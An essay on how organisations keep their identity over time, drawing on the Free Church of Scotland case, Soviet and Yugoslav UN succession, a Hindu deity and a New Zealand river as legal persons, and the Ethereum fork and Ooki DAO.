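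The majority relied on arguments about power. Lord Davey said that the Barrier Act regulated whatever powers the Assembly had but gave it no new ones. Lord Alverstone accepted that the Assembly could change doctrine, but not so as to "subvert or destroy" fundamental principles. As The Spectator put it in *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904), no church could alter its creed at its own discretion unless a deed clearly reserved that power. A church with such a deed could presumably change its creed and remain the same church.

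The two sides therefore agreed more than it first appears about what makes a church the same, since both looked for the body that had continued under the original constitution, as Marshall did in the Dartmouth case. They disagreed about what that constitution allowed, because the founders had not said clearly whether their successors could give up the Establishment principle. The majority presumed that the successors could not, while Macnaghten presumed that they could.

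French's account of corporate decisions helps to explain how 27 votes could defeat 643. A vote is an organisation's decision only if the organisation's rules give the voters authority to make it. In the view of the majority of the judges, the Assembly had no authority to abandon the Establishment principle, so the 643 had all left the Free Church on the same day rather than taken it into a union. Getzler likewise explains the judgment as holding that departing from the founding principles amounted to seceding.

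Orr, who belonged to the united church and was furious about the result, makes a good argument against Halsbury's use of the donors' intentions. In 1843 the Free Church sent William Cunningham to raise money in America. When churches there asked about the Free Church's attitude to the state, he replied that the question of establishment was "purely theoretical", and many thousands of pounds followed. A donor in 1880 was supporting a church whose Assembly had called in 1875 for an end to the existing establishment. It is hard to see why Chalmers's opinions should determine the purpose of these gifts.

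Macnaghten's own conclusion has a different weakness. He thought the Free Church had "preserved her identity" while receiving another church "into her bosom". But a United Presbyterian could have said that his church had survived and received the Free Church. Like a merged company, the united church can't have been identical with both of its predecessors. Macnaghten's dissent would have been easier to defend if he had claimed only that the united church was the Free Church's lawful successor and so could inherit its property.

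### What Parliament changed

The Free Church had too few ministers and members to use what it had won. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Scottish Church Dispute*, 1905), it held 121 churches by the spring of 1905 and had regained 42 by court order. It had also sent United Free ministers 115 notices warning that it might soon need their houses. A royal commission reported that the Free Church could not carry out all the trusts.

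Parliament responded with the *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905*, which gave five commissioners the power to divide the property in whatever way they thought "fair and equitable". The Free Church would normally receive a local congregation's property if at least a third of the remaining members and adherents belonged to it, even if the rest wanted to stay in the united church. No court could review the commissioners' orders.

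One peer protested in a debate that the Free Church owned the property as fully as the lords owned theirs (Hansard, 1905). The government went ahead, and by 1908 the commissioners had allocated £484,508 to the Free Church, according to the Free Presbyterian Magazine's *Notes and Comments* (1908).

The Act left the judges' answer about identity in place. Parliament still called the minority "the Free Church", but no longer let it keep everything merely because it was the original. Merger statutes similarly separate identity from liability when they pass a company's debts to another company that did not incur them.

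Other churches asked Parliament to approve their unions in advance. Three Methodist churches united in 1932 under a 1929 Act that prevented the new church from changing its doctrinal standards without further legislation. They avoided a lawsuit about what their constitution allowed, but the Methodists needed another Act in the 1970s to gain control over their own doctrine.

The Free Church divided again in January 2000, when 22 ministers left to form the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). They too claimed to be the true heirs of 1843 and went to court over the property. In 2005 a Scottish judge rejected their claim because they had not shown that the majority had abandoned a fundamental principle. The 1904 decision had not given minorities a general right to keep the name and buildings.

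### Two seats at the United Nations

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United Nations had no procedure for deciding which successor, if any, should keep a dissolved member's seat. The Soviet seat was especially valuable because it was one of the five permanent seats on the Security Council, each with a veto. On 21 December, eleven of the republics met at Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, declared that the country was ceasing to exist, and agreed to support Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership. Three days later President Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia was doing so. No member objected formally, the UN held no vote, and Russia's diplomats took over the seat. The UN Charter still lists the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics among the permanent members.

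Yugoslavia had six republics, and by the spring of 1992 four had left: Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. On 27 April the other two, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. They announced that the new state continued the legal personality of the old socialist federation and would honour all its international commitments. The four republics that had left said that the old state had dissolved and that all five new states were its equal successors. An arbitration commission set up by the European Community agreed with them.

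In *Resolution 777 (1992)*, the UN Security Council considered that the old state had "ceased to exist". It said the Federal Republic could not continue the membership automatically and recommended that it apply to join. The Council also recalled an earlier resolution noting that the Federal Republic's claim "has not been generally accepted". Three days later the General Assembly adopted the recommendation by 127 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions, in a resolution titled *Recommendation of the Security Council of 19 September 1992*. The Assembly's resolution left out the statement that the old state had ceased to exist.

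The result was confusing. The Federal Republic could not take part in the General Assembly, but the UN's chief lawyer advised that the resolution had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. For eight years, the old federation's flag continued to fly outside the headquarters, its nameplate stayed in the Assembly hall, and diplomats from Belgrade ran its mission. After Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000, the new government applied for membership, and the General Assembly admitted the country on 1 November.

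Size might explain some of the difference between the two cases. Russia had about half of the Soviet Union's people and three-quarters of its land, while Serbia and Montenegro had less than half of Yugoslavia's people and about two-fifths of its land. But no rule set a size threshold. Politics mattered too, since Russia had a huge nuclear arsenal and few governments wanted to reopen the question of who should have a veto, whereas the Federal Republic was under sanctions for its part in the Bosnian war. The clearest difference is that the other Soviet republics had agreed to Russia's claim, while the other Yugoslav republics opposed Belgrade's.

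Even the Russian case leaves identity unsettled. A UN seat, like a debt, can pass from one state to another, so Russia's possession of the Soviet seat doesn't prove that Russia is the same state as the Soviet Union. Diplomats often call Russia the "continuator" of the Soviet Union, which implies more than succession. But at Alma-Ata the republics declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist on the same day that they supported Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine argued that Russia had never properly acquired the seat. Russia kept it, but no court had ever issued a ruling that could settle the dispute.

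### Three judgments about one state

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, could not avoid the question of Yugoslavia's status so easily. With narrow exceptions, it is open only to states that are parties to its Statute. UN members are parties automatically, so it mattered whether the Federal Republic had been a member between 1992 and 2000. The Court considered its position in three cases or stages of cases:

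| Judgment | Who sued, and when | Could the Court hear the case? |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Bosnia sued the Federal Republic in 1993 | Yes; the Court did not decide whether it was a UN member |
| 2004 | The Federal Republic sued NATO states in 1999 | No; it had not been a UN member in 1999 |
| 2007 | Bosnia's suit of 1993, at its final stage | Yes; the 1996 ruling was final |

Bosnia accused the Federal Republic of breaching the Genocide Convention, which the old Yugoslavia had ratified. The Federal Republic could not easily argue that it was a new state and so not bound by the treaty, because it still claimed to be the old state. In 1996 the Court relied on the Federal Republic's 1992 promise to keep the old state's commitments, and noted that nobody disputed that the Convention bound it. The Court held that it had jurisdiction without deciding whether the Federal Republic was a UN member.

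The government that took office in 2000 gave up the claim to be the old state. It then asked the Court to revise the 1996 judgment, arguing that a country that had just joined the UN could not have been a member already. The Court refused in 2003, because revision requires a fact that existed when the judgment was given, and the country was admitted four years later. It added that the admission had not retroactively changed the country's peculiar position between 1992 and 2000.

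The second judgment arose from NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, over which Belgrade had sued ten NATO members. In 2004 the Court dismissed the eight cases still pending. It now held that the country had not been a UN member when it sued and so had no access to the Court. The judges were unanimous on the result, but seven objected to the reasoning, partly because it cast doubt on Bosnia's case, in which the Court had yet to give a final judgment.

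By 2007 the country's lawyers had used that doubt to argue that if it had been outside the UN in 1999, it had also been outside in 1993, and the Court could not have heard Bosnia's claim. The Court rejected this argument by ten votes to five. It held that its 1996 judgment must have settled, by implication, that the state could appear before it, and that the parties could not reopen a final judgment. It then found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in 1995 and to punish those responsible.

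The judgments are hard to reconcile. The country's relation to the UN did not change between 1993 and 1999, yet under the judgments it could be sued before the Court in 1993 but could not sue there in 1999. If it had continued the old state's membership, the reasoning of 2004 was wrong. If it hadn't, the Court had no sound basis for assuming in 1996 that the country could appear before it. Strictly, the judgments don't contradict each other, since in 2007 the Court did not say that the country had been a member, only that it was too late to ask. But a judgment's finality is a reason to stop arguing about a question, not evidence that the first answer was correct. Treating the 1996 answer as final is especially odd because the Court had never discussed it.

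The Court took yet another approach in 2008, in a case that Croatia had brought in July 1999. It held that the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia's admission to the UN in 2000 had cured the earlier obstacle. The Court had not treated the admission as a cure in 2004, when it dismissed the suits against the NATO states, even though those suits had begun only about nine weeks before Croatia's and the admission had come long before the dismissal.

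### Whether a group can choose its past

Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, argues that the identity of some groups over time depends on human decisions, including the group's own. A banknote is money because people accept that paper of that kind counts as money. Groups also depend on acceptance, but unlike banknotes they can have a view about their own history. This account suggests that we should not expect to discover a single hidden fact that settles which successor is the original.

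Jansen says people rarely dispute that a formal group is the same group if it keeps its constitution. When the facts leave room for doubt, the group can count an earlier organisation either as an earlier phase of itself or as a precursor, which would make the two distinct. Germany treats each election as producing a new, numbered Bundestag, while the United States treats its Senate as the same body with some new members. Jansen thinks either way of counting could fit the facts.

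Jansen's main example is Poland, which disappeared as an independent state in 1795 when its neighbours divided it. It returned in 1918, fell to Germany and the Soviet Union in 1939, and has existed again since 1945. Its borders, population and constitution differed each time. In Jansen's view, the state of 1918 was the old Poland again because the Poles wanted it to be, and they could have founded a new state instead.

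He admits two kinds of limit. The first comes from logic and the kind of group involved. Two distinct states can't both be the old Poland, and people can't become a family merely by declaring themselves one. The second is social. If a few enthusiasts announce that they have restored an ancient kingdom and claim its land, the announcement will fail because the present owners won't accept it.

Jansen's treatment of Germany shows how hard such decisions are to describe accurately. He says that both German states after 1949 presented themselves as successors to the old Reich, and that only West Germany accepted its liabilities. But in 1973 West Germany's constitutional court held that the Federal Republic was identical with the Reich as a state, not its successor, though only "partly identical" as regards territory. Numerical identity cannot be partial, so the court must have meant something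 else, perhaps that one state had lost control of some of its land. In any case, West Germany did not take the position that Jansen attributes to it.

The Free Church presents a harder problem for his thesis. In 1900 each side decided that it was the church of 1843. Jansen's logical limit implies that at most one side was right, but does not show which. We cannot ask what the Free Church decided, as we might with the Poles, because the two sides disagreed about whether the Assembly's vote was the church's decision. A group can choose its past only if we already know who belongs to it and who may speak for it, and the judges in 1904 had to settle both questions. The church's written constitution did not prevent the dispute, because the parties were arguing about what it allowed.

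His thesis works better for Yugoslavia. In 1992 the Federal Republic chose to regard the old state as an earlier phase of itself, and the choice failed because other governments would not accept it. In 2000 it chose to be a new state, and they agreed at once. The effect of the second choice on the years in between is less clear. If groups decide what counts as their past, perhaps the Federal Republic had been a new state all along, as its lawyers began to argue. But that would let a state claim continuity while it wanted the old state's seat and embassies, then deny it when sued. The Court's use of the 1992 declaration suggests a sensible restriction, which is that a state can be held to its promise to honour its predecessor's treaties even if its claim to be that predecessor fails.

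Russia made the same choice and succeeded, in large part because the other republics agreed to it at Alma-Ata. Russia's choice alone is therefore a poor explanation of the outcome. Jansen could accept this, because he gives outsiders' judgements a role. But if outsiders can defeat a group's choice or help it succeed, then the group is making a claim, and outsiders have a large say in whether it becomes true.

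### A court above the parties, or only other states

The House of Lords could give one answer that applied to everyone. After August 1904, a bank with a Free Church account knew whose signature to accept. The losing side thought the ruling monstrous but had to obey it. The judges could also apply an existing body of law, even where the church's own constitution was unclear, and Parliament could change the consequences when they proved unworkable. But the ruling doesn't show that the judges discovered a fact about the church that the 643 had missed. Two able judges read the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion. On a panel of six, one more vote on their side would have produced a tie, and the Scottish ruling in favour of the united church would have stood.

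States have no equivalent authority above them to settle such questions. The International Court can decide a case between states, but its judgment binds only those states, and it does not admit members to the UN. Other governments can accept a state's claim to be the original, reject it or avoid the issue, and their responses may differ from one another and from one purpose to another. One country could therefore have a mission at the UN but no voice in the Assembly, and could be bound by the old state's treaties without keeping the old state's UN membership. Blockchain users are in a similar position when the chain splits and nobody has authority to say which branch is the original.

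International lawyers have long argued about whether recognition creates states or merely acknowledges them. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by others, and the Federal Republic fits that view well. It had a government, an army and about ten million people throughout the 1990s, whatever other governments thought of it. But it could not establish by itself that it was the state that had joined the UN in 1945. Recognition therefore seems to matter more to which state something is than to whether it is a state.

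Without a court, the parties can settle most of what a court would decide by agreement. In 2001 the five Yugoslav successors signed an agreement as equals that divided the old federation's foreign financial assets by fixed shares, with 38 per cent going to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Two years later Serbia and Montenegro rewrote their constitution and agreed that if one of them left, the other would keep the state's international position. When Montenegro left in June 2006, Serbia kept the UN seat without a dispute, and Montenegro applied as a new state and became a member that month.

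## A Hindu deity and a New Zealand river: legal persons that do not act for themselves

Montenegro's government applied for its UN seat, and the Free Church's ministers sued for its property, but some legal persons have no members who could do such things. Indian courts treat the deity of a Hindu shrine as the owner of land that donors have dedicated to it, and New Zealand's Parliament has made a river a legal person. Both can hold property for generations and appear in court, but people have to make every legal decision for them.

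### Three brothers and a household god

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu in Calcutta, consecrated an image of a deity in a room of his house, where his family worshipped it. He died in 1846, leaving instructions for his widow to spend 600 rupees a month on the worship. His adopted son, Jadulal, later built a hall for worship between two adjoining houses. In 1888 Jadulal signed a deed dedicating premises there to the deity. Under the deed, nobody could remove the deity unless the family provided another building of at least the same value.

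Shaw (1925), in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, explains how Jadulal's three sons quarrelled over this deed. After Jadulal's death, an arbitrator gave two of them the houses beside the hall and the third, Pramatha, money to build a home. From 1910 the brothers took year-long turns in charge of the worship. Pramatha moved the image to his own house for his turns in 1911 and 1914. When he wanted to move it again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna, who had been a minor both earlier times, objected that the deed forbade it.

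The case went to the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from British India. Lord Shaw, giving its judgment, first rejected an argument that the image was ordinary family property. A lawyer in the Calcutta appeal had said, when pressed, that Jadulal could have thrown the family's images into the river, in which case he could presumably also have decided where they would stay for ever. Lord Shaw held that, on long-established authority, a Hindu idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. The shebait, the person in charge of its worship and property, had powers like those of someone who manages an infant heir's estate. Jadulal's gift of a building for the deity's use did not give away the deity itself.

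The deity could therefore live elsewhere. Shaw wrote that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and that the shebait expressed this will as the deity's guardian. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that a deity, "or those who speak for him on earth", need not take advantage of a gift. So if Pramatha decided during his turn to move the image, his decision would count as the deity's, as long as the worship remained reverent and the rest of the family could take part.

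But the brothers had been fighting over their own rights, and nobody in the case represented the deity, whose interests the result might affect. The Privy Council therefore set aside both Calcutta decisions and sent the case back for the court there to appoint a disinterested "next friend", someone who conducts a lawsuit for a party that cannot do so itself. The court was also to hear from the women of the family, who could worship the deity but not manage its affairs, and to draw up a scheme for the worship. A shebait's decisions can thus count as the deity's will, but a court can appoint someone else to represent the deity when the shebait's own interests are at stake.

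### When the image is gone

A deity's legal personality can outlast its image. In one case, a Maharaja of Burdwan gave a family land to support the worship of an image of Shiva. A river flood later washed the image away, and the Maharaja set up a new one in the same village. The family refused to perform the worship there because the original was gone. A Calcutta court held that the endowment had survived and that the family still held the land for its original purpose.

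An endowment can also begin before the deity's image exists. A man who died in 1890 left his property for the worship of the goddess Kali, but nobody consecrated the image until 1894. The Calcutta judges upheld the gift because, in the chief justice's words, "the pious purpose is still the legatee".

Both cases appear in the Supreme Court of India's *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), the judgment on the disputed religious site at Ayodhya. The judges concluded that the law confers legal personality on the founder's pious purpose, and that the deity's image is the material form through which that purpose has legal relations. Hindus can therefore immerse an image in water as a religious practice without ending the endowment.

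However, purpose alone can't distinguish one deity from another in law. If two founders endowed the worship of Kali in the same words, their endowments would still be two owners with separate land. The law has to tell them apart by something more particular, such as who made the dedication or where the worship takes place. The Supreme Court of India saw a similar difficulty in treating God as a legal person. Because Hindus understand the Supreme Being as present everywhere, a court could not say where one legal person ended and the next began. The judges quoted an English case about a statue of Shiva that a company had bought in London. If God owned every endowment, two temples that sued each other would be the same legal person. In practice, people identify an idol by its temple.

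The owner's purpose can also change. A Bombay judge, whom the Supreme Court of India quotes with approval, said that the state may redirect an endowment whose purpose has become "impracticable, useless or pernicious". It is easier to say that the original dedication identifies the legal person and that a court can later change what its property is for. If the owner were simply the purpose, a new purpose would require a new owner.

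At Ayodhya, Hindus and Muslims both claimed a plot of 1,500 square yards. Hindus believed Lord Ram was born there, and a mosque had stood on the site until it was destroyed in 1992. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits included the deity and the birthplace itself. Nobody disputed that the deity was a legal person, but it had no recognised shebait, or manager. A religious order called the Nirmohi Akhara claimed to hold that office, but the court rejected the claim because the order had managed the site only intermittently. When a deity has no recognised shebait, a worshipper may sue on its behalf as its next friend. Deccan Herald's *How Ram Lalla acquired personhood and became a legal entity* describes how Triloki Nath Pandey became next friend when Verma retired from the role. The deity remained the same plaintiff, even though its next friend had changed and it had no shebait.

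The court refused to treat the birthplace as a legal person, because the devotees' faith alone would then defeat every competing claim to own the land. In a passage that the journalist Prakash quotes, the judges added that without this faith the land had no distinguishing features. They still awarded the site to the deity's side, mainly because Hindus had better evidence of possession. They also held that Muslims had been wrongly deprived of the mosque and ordered the authorities to provide five acres for a new one.

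Courts chose the deity as owner partly for convenience. A Madras judge pointed out in 1904 that they could have treated the community of worshippers as the legal person instead, with the same practical results. Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that giving personhood to an idol amounts to giving rights to the community behind it. That community might be organised well enough to be a group agent, while an idol is not an agent. Courts could therefore give the same land and legal protection to an owner whether or not it was an agent.

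### A river with two guardians

Two years before the Ayodhya judgment, the New Zealand Parliament passed the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* to settle historical claims by the Māori people of the Whanganui River. In one section, Parliament recognised Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", comprising the river from the mountains to the sea with all its physical and metaphysical elements. In another, it declared this whole to be a legal person. In the view of the Māori Law Review (2016), a parliamentary committee had conflated these two steps. They differ because Parliament could recognise only something that already existed, whereas legal personality began with the declaration.

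For most purposes the river includes its tributaries, the lakes and wetlands connected to it, and their beds, within a catchment that officials have marked on a survey plan. But Te Awa Tupua does not own everything that is part of it. Parliament gave it most of the riverbed that the Crown owned, but left the rest of the bed with its existing owners and gave Te Awa Tupua no property in the water or the fish. Because making the river a person did not extinguish anyone else's title, it avoided the consequence that troubled the Indian judges.

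The river can't sell or mortgage the bed it received from the Crown. If it naturally changes course and runs over certain other Crown land, it then owns that land too, and some of the land it leaves behind goes back to the Crown. It can be liable like any other legal person, but not for contamination from when the Crown held the land, or for structures already on the bed. If its guardians can't meet a liability connected with this land, they must notify ministers and the trustees of a Whanganui Māori trust, who may agree to help.

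The guardians hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which is meant to be the river's "human face". The tribes with interests in the river nominate one of the two guardians, and a government minister nominates the other. The nominators jointly appoint both for three years. The guardians must act in the river's interests, and they are not personally liable for what they do in office in good faith. The first two were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. The Whanganui Chronicle described theirs as "a singular role" in which they represent neither the Crown nor the tribes.

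In 2022, Parliament filled a gap in the arrangement by adding a rule that a guardian whose term has run out normally stays in office until someone reappoints or replaces them. The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* has a separate clause for transfers of land that may include part of the riverbed belonging to Te Awa Tupua.

The guardians have less control over the river than its status might suggest. They administer a fund for its health, worth $30 million according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, and their consent may be needed to use the riverbed. But taking or damming the water requires permission from the ordinary authorities, not the guardians. Those authorities must consider the river's status but need not treat it as decisive. Permissions that predate the Act remain valid.

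The river and the deity would both remain legal persons if their guardians were replaced. The deity would also remain one if its image were lost, but the river depends more closely on something physical. The Act defines the river by water that flows "continuously or intermittently", so if it dried up permanently, lawyers would have to decide whether the legal person still existed. Parliament could also end the legal person by repealing the Act, even though the river would still flow.

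### The guardians' consistency

The law can meet the first three of Perrier and Bennett's conditions for both the deity and the river. It makes the deity identifiable by its dedication and the river by its catchment. They have continuity because each guardian takes over from the last under the existing rules. They have persistence because the deity survives the loss of its image, the river survives a change of course, and both survive a vacancy among their guardians.

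Whether the deity or the river acts consistently depends on the people who act for it. If the Mullick brothers had continued their rotation under Shaw's ruling, the deity's will in 1917 would have been to move to Pramatha's house. In 1919, when Pradyumna's turn came, its will could have been never to leave the hall, even if each brother's own opinions were consistent. The river's two guardians must decide together, so they are less likely to alternate in this way, but they cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If they contradicted themselves, the river could not correct them.

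The river therefore has a legal identity without being an agent in List and Pettit's sense. It may flood a farm, but not because of any belief about the farm. Devotees may well believe that a deity has a mind, and the Supreme Court of India declined to judge their faith. Its legal reasoning does not depend on whether they are right, because the court said that an object "cannot express any will" even after it becomes a legal person. That seems to contradict Shaw, unless by the idol's will he meant a decision that the law attributes to it. A guardian can similarly sign a contract to sell a baby's house without the baby having chosen to sell it.

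A company can't sign anything either, so if directors' decisions can belong to a group agent, perhaps guardians' decisions can too. Te Pou Tupua has a mandate, money to spend, advisers, and a duty to publish an annual report, and its two members have to reach decisions together. If they keep a record of past decisions and abide by them, they could form a group agent. The case is weaker for the Mullick brothers, because each managed the worship alone during his year.

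Even if the guardians form a group agent, that agent is not the river. Parliament could abolish their office, Te Pou Tupua, and appoint a different body to speak for Te Awa Tupua, and the river would still be the same legal person. The two are therefore distinct, just as the Supreme Court would be distinct from an ethics committee with the same members. For tax purposes, Parliament deemed Te Awa Tupua and Te Pou Tupua to be the same person, which would have been unnecessary if they already were. It also made them jointly and severally liable for the tax, which treats them as two persons.

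The objector has better support in one of the values that Parliament set out in the Act, which describes Te Awa Tupua as "a singular entity comprised of many elements and communities", working together for its health. If the communities are part of the river, it does have members of a kind, and they might be able to form a view together. But the Act does not make Te Awa Tupua depend on their doing so. If they quarrelled and stopped meeting, it would still own its part of the riverbed.

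## The DAO and Ooki DAO: organisations defined by code

A deity or a river can act in law only through people who hold an office. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an attempt to run an organisation without officers. Its members vote on proposals using tokens, which are units on a blockchain. A program on the same blockchain counts the votes and carries out the result. Suppose 200 people pool their money in a DAO that lends to small farms, and one of them proposes a loan to an orchard. If the proposal wins enough votes before the deadline, the program sends the orchard the money without needing a treasurer's approval, and no treasurer can block the payment.

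A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks. Each block refers to the one before it, which makes it very hard to alter an old entry unnoticed. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also stores and runs programs, which can hold Ethereum's currency, ether, in their own accounts. In Ethereum's early years, operators called miners competed to add each new block by solving a computational puzzle, and the winner earned ether.

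Such a record gives exact answers to some questions that are hard to answer about a company. A DAO's program has a fixed address, and anyone can look up which accounts hold its tokens, how they voted and what the program paid out. Attribution rules determine which acts count as a company's, but a DAO's acts might seem to be whatever its program does. It was therefore reasonable to hope that code could define an organisation as law defines a company.

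### The loss and the fork

The first large DAO, called simply The DAO, was an investment fund that raised ether worth about $150 million from thousands of people in the spring of 2016. Its members would vote on which projects to back. In June someone exploited a flaw in its program and began moving the ether out. *Stick a fork in it* (Kiffer, Levin and Mislove) puts the loss at roughly $50 million, while Fortune (2022) gives $60 million. The flaw was in The DAO's program, not in Ethereum itself, so the withdrawals were valid transactions under Ethereum's rules. Some people concluded that nobody had done anything wrong, because the members had agreed to be bound by the code.

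No bank or other authority could reverse the payments. A group of friendly hackers tried to take the money back and partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016). The remaining option was to change Ethereum itself through a hard fork. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) describes a hard fork as a rule change that is not backwards compatible, so computers that have not installed it reject the new blocks.

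The Ethereum Foundation supported the blockchain's development, but Wilcke (2016) wrote on its blog, in *To fork or not to fork*, that neither the foundation nor "any other single entity" could decide whether to fork. An online poll, with votes weighted by the voter's ether, would instead determine the default setting in one of the main Ethereum programs. The fork won 87 per cent of the vote, but the voters held only about 5.5 per cent of all ether, and a quarter of the support came from a single address.

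The fork took effect on 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000. It moved about 12 million ether from accounts connected with The DAO into a new program, from which members could withdraw one ether for every hundred tokens. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85 per cent of miners had adopted it.

The fork left June's withdrawals in Ethereum's earlier blocks, though it is often described as erasing the theft from Ethereum's history. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* lists only a transfer of ether out of certain accounts. The new software overrode the effect of the withdrawals by moving balances without the account holders' consent, which the old rules did not allow.

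Some miners refused the change and kept adding blocks under the old rules. This created two chains that shared every block before number 1,920,000. The chain that adopted the change kept the name Ethereum, and its currency is now abbreviated ETH. The other became Ethereum Classic, with a currency called ETC.

### Which chain was Ethereum

The minority had a good claim to the original chain, since its rules had not changed between 19 and 21 July. In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) accused the foundation of violating principles it had promised to uphold. The declaration also held that "code is law", so nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason. Unlike the Free Church minority, Ethereum Classic's supporters had no court that could award them the name, and they renamed what they considered the original blockchain so that people could find it.

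An article in Bitcoin Magazine defends their claim by comparing a blockchain's software to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and its transaction data to the passengers. On this argument, programmers can replace every plank without causing confusion as long as the passengers stay aboard, but Ethereum's fork built a new ship with different passengers. This overstates the change, because both chains carry the same transactions up to the fork, including the attacker's, and differ only after it.

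Keeping the old rules is not a reliable criterion either. Ethereum Classic has since capped the supply of its currency, and Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022. If any change of rules made a new blockchain, neither would be the Ethereum of 2015. The declaration allows technical upgrades but forbids changes that violate the "sanctity of the ledger". Someone then has to judge which kind each proposed change is, much as the judges in the Free Church case had to decide which doctrines were fundamental.

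Ethereum had a rule for choosing between competing chains. When two miners add a block at almost the same moment, the computers on the network follow whichever chain comes to contain more computational work, and the other is abandoned. But each computer compares only chains that are valid under its own software's rules. Computers with the new software rejected Ethereum Classic's blocks, and computers with the old software rejected Ethereum's, so both groups could apply the rule correctly and never agree on a chain.

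The outcome depended on what people did. Kiffer and colleagues ran computers on both the Ethereum and Ethereum Classic networks and downloaded the full records of each. They estimate that Ethereum Classic lost about 90 per cent of its network at once. For almost a day it produced hardly any blocks, and the average gap between them rose above 1,200 seconds, against a target of 14. It took two days to recover. Over the following two weeks, mining on Ethereum fell while mining on Ethereum Classic rose by a similar amount. This suggests that some miners had changed their minds, but the researchers could not confirm it because the records do not identify miners.

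The old chain, Ethereum Classic, seems to have survived largely because an exchange listed its currency. *The Night Poloniex Listed Ethereum Classic* recounts Torpey's messages with a miner called Wiz, who at one point had 40 per cent of the chain's mining power. Wiz thought he and the founders of Ethereum Classic were almost the only people still mining it, and he was considering giving up. Less than two hours later, the Poloniex exchange began trading the currency. Wiz's coins were soon worth more than $20,000, and other miners arrived. This is one participant's account, but it fits the pattern in the measurements.

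Poloniex helped the old chain survive, but the forked chain kept the name Ethereum. The foundation owned the trademark, and Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that it would concentrate its resources on the forked chain, which most Ethereum software would select by default. *SoK* (2018), a paper on decentralised ledgers, observes that after a split one branch usually keeps the project's name and credibility while the other has to build a new brand. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (2026) reports that developers, miners and users all have influence in Bitcoin, but exchanges, payment firms and large merchants define which chain the market treats as Bitcoin.

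Such choices can be informal. When Bitcoin split by accident in March 2013, developers, exchanges and the operators of large mining pools met in an online chat and took about four hours to pick the chain they would support. *Archy and Anarchic Chains* (2016), which describes the episode, concludes that a public blockchain can have a main chain in fact but never in law, because no outside authority can say which chain is the true one. The philosopher Bradley Rettler, writing for CoinDesk, compares hard forks to fan fiction, which makes sense only if there are rules about which stories are canon. Ethereum's software had no rule to determine which chain was canonical after the July 2016 split.

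The split also duplicated everyone's holdings, so a person with ten ether before the fork had ten ETH and ten ETC after it. At first, a transaction signed for one chain was also valid on the other. If a holder signed an order to pay a friend ten ETH, anyone could copy it to the other chain, where it would pay the friend ten ETC as well. To prevent this, programmers later gave each chain an identifying number, like a company's number in the register, to include in signed transactions. Ethereum's is 1 and Ethereum Classic's is 61.

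The DAO split along with the chain. Its program now existed on both chains, at the same address and with the same code, token holders and past votes. If the code was the organisation, the two copies were equally good candidates for being The DAO, as with Lefty and Righty.

### Papers in a chat box

Ooki DAO also began with a company. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, bZeroX LLC operated trading software on Ethereum from 2019 to 2021. The company's founders then handed control of the software to the holders of a token, who governed it as bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, considered the software an illegal trading platform both when the company ran it and when the DAO did.

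In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its two founders and, on the same day, sued the DAO. A settlement with the company alone would have left the platform in the hands of its new controllers, many of them known only by their account addresses. According to the CFTC (2023), the founders had set up the DAO "with an evasive purpose", so they could run the platform without answering to the law.

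A lawsuit can't go ahead until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki DAO had no registered office where they could be delivered. With the court's permission, the CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its discussion forum. Industry groups and investors, who were not defendants, objected that the CFTC was trying to sue a piece of technology. Judge William Orrick had the CFTC serve the two founders as well, since they held tokens, and then ruled that the DAO had been properly served. According to the law firm Proskauer, he found that the CFTC had alleged enough to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under California law.

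An unincorporated association is a group of people who have joined together for a common purpose without registering. California courts ask whether the group acts under a common name and whether fairness requires them to treat it as a legal entity. The founders of a company choose to make it a legal person, but Ooki DAO became a defendant because a court decided that it would be unfair to let its members act together without being held responsible as a group.

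The CFTC counted token holders as members if they had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from bringing the case on that basis. Under the CFTC's test, a holder who voted against every illegal trade would be a member, while one who hoped to profit from the trades but never voted would not. The blockchain listed every token holder and vote exactly, but it contained no definition of a member, so the regulator had to supply one.

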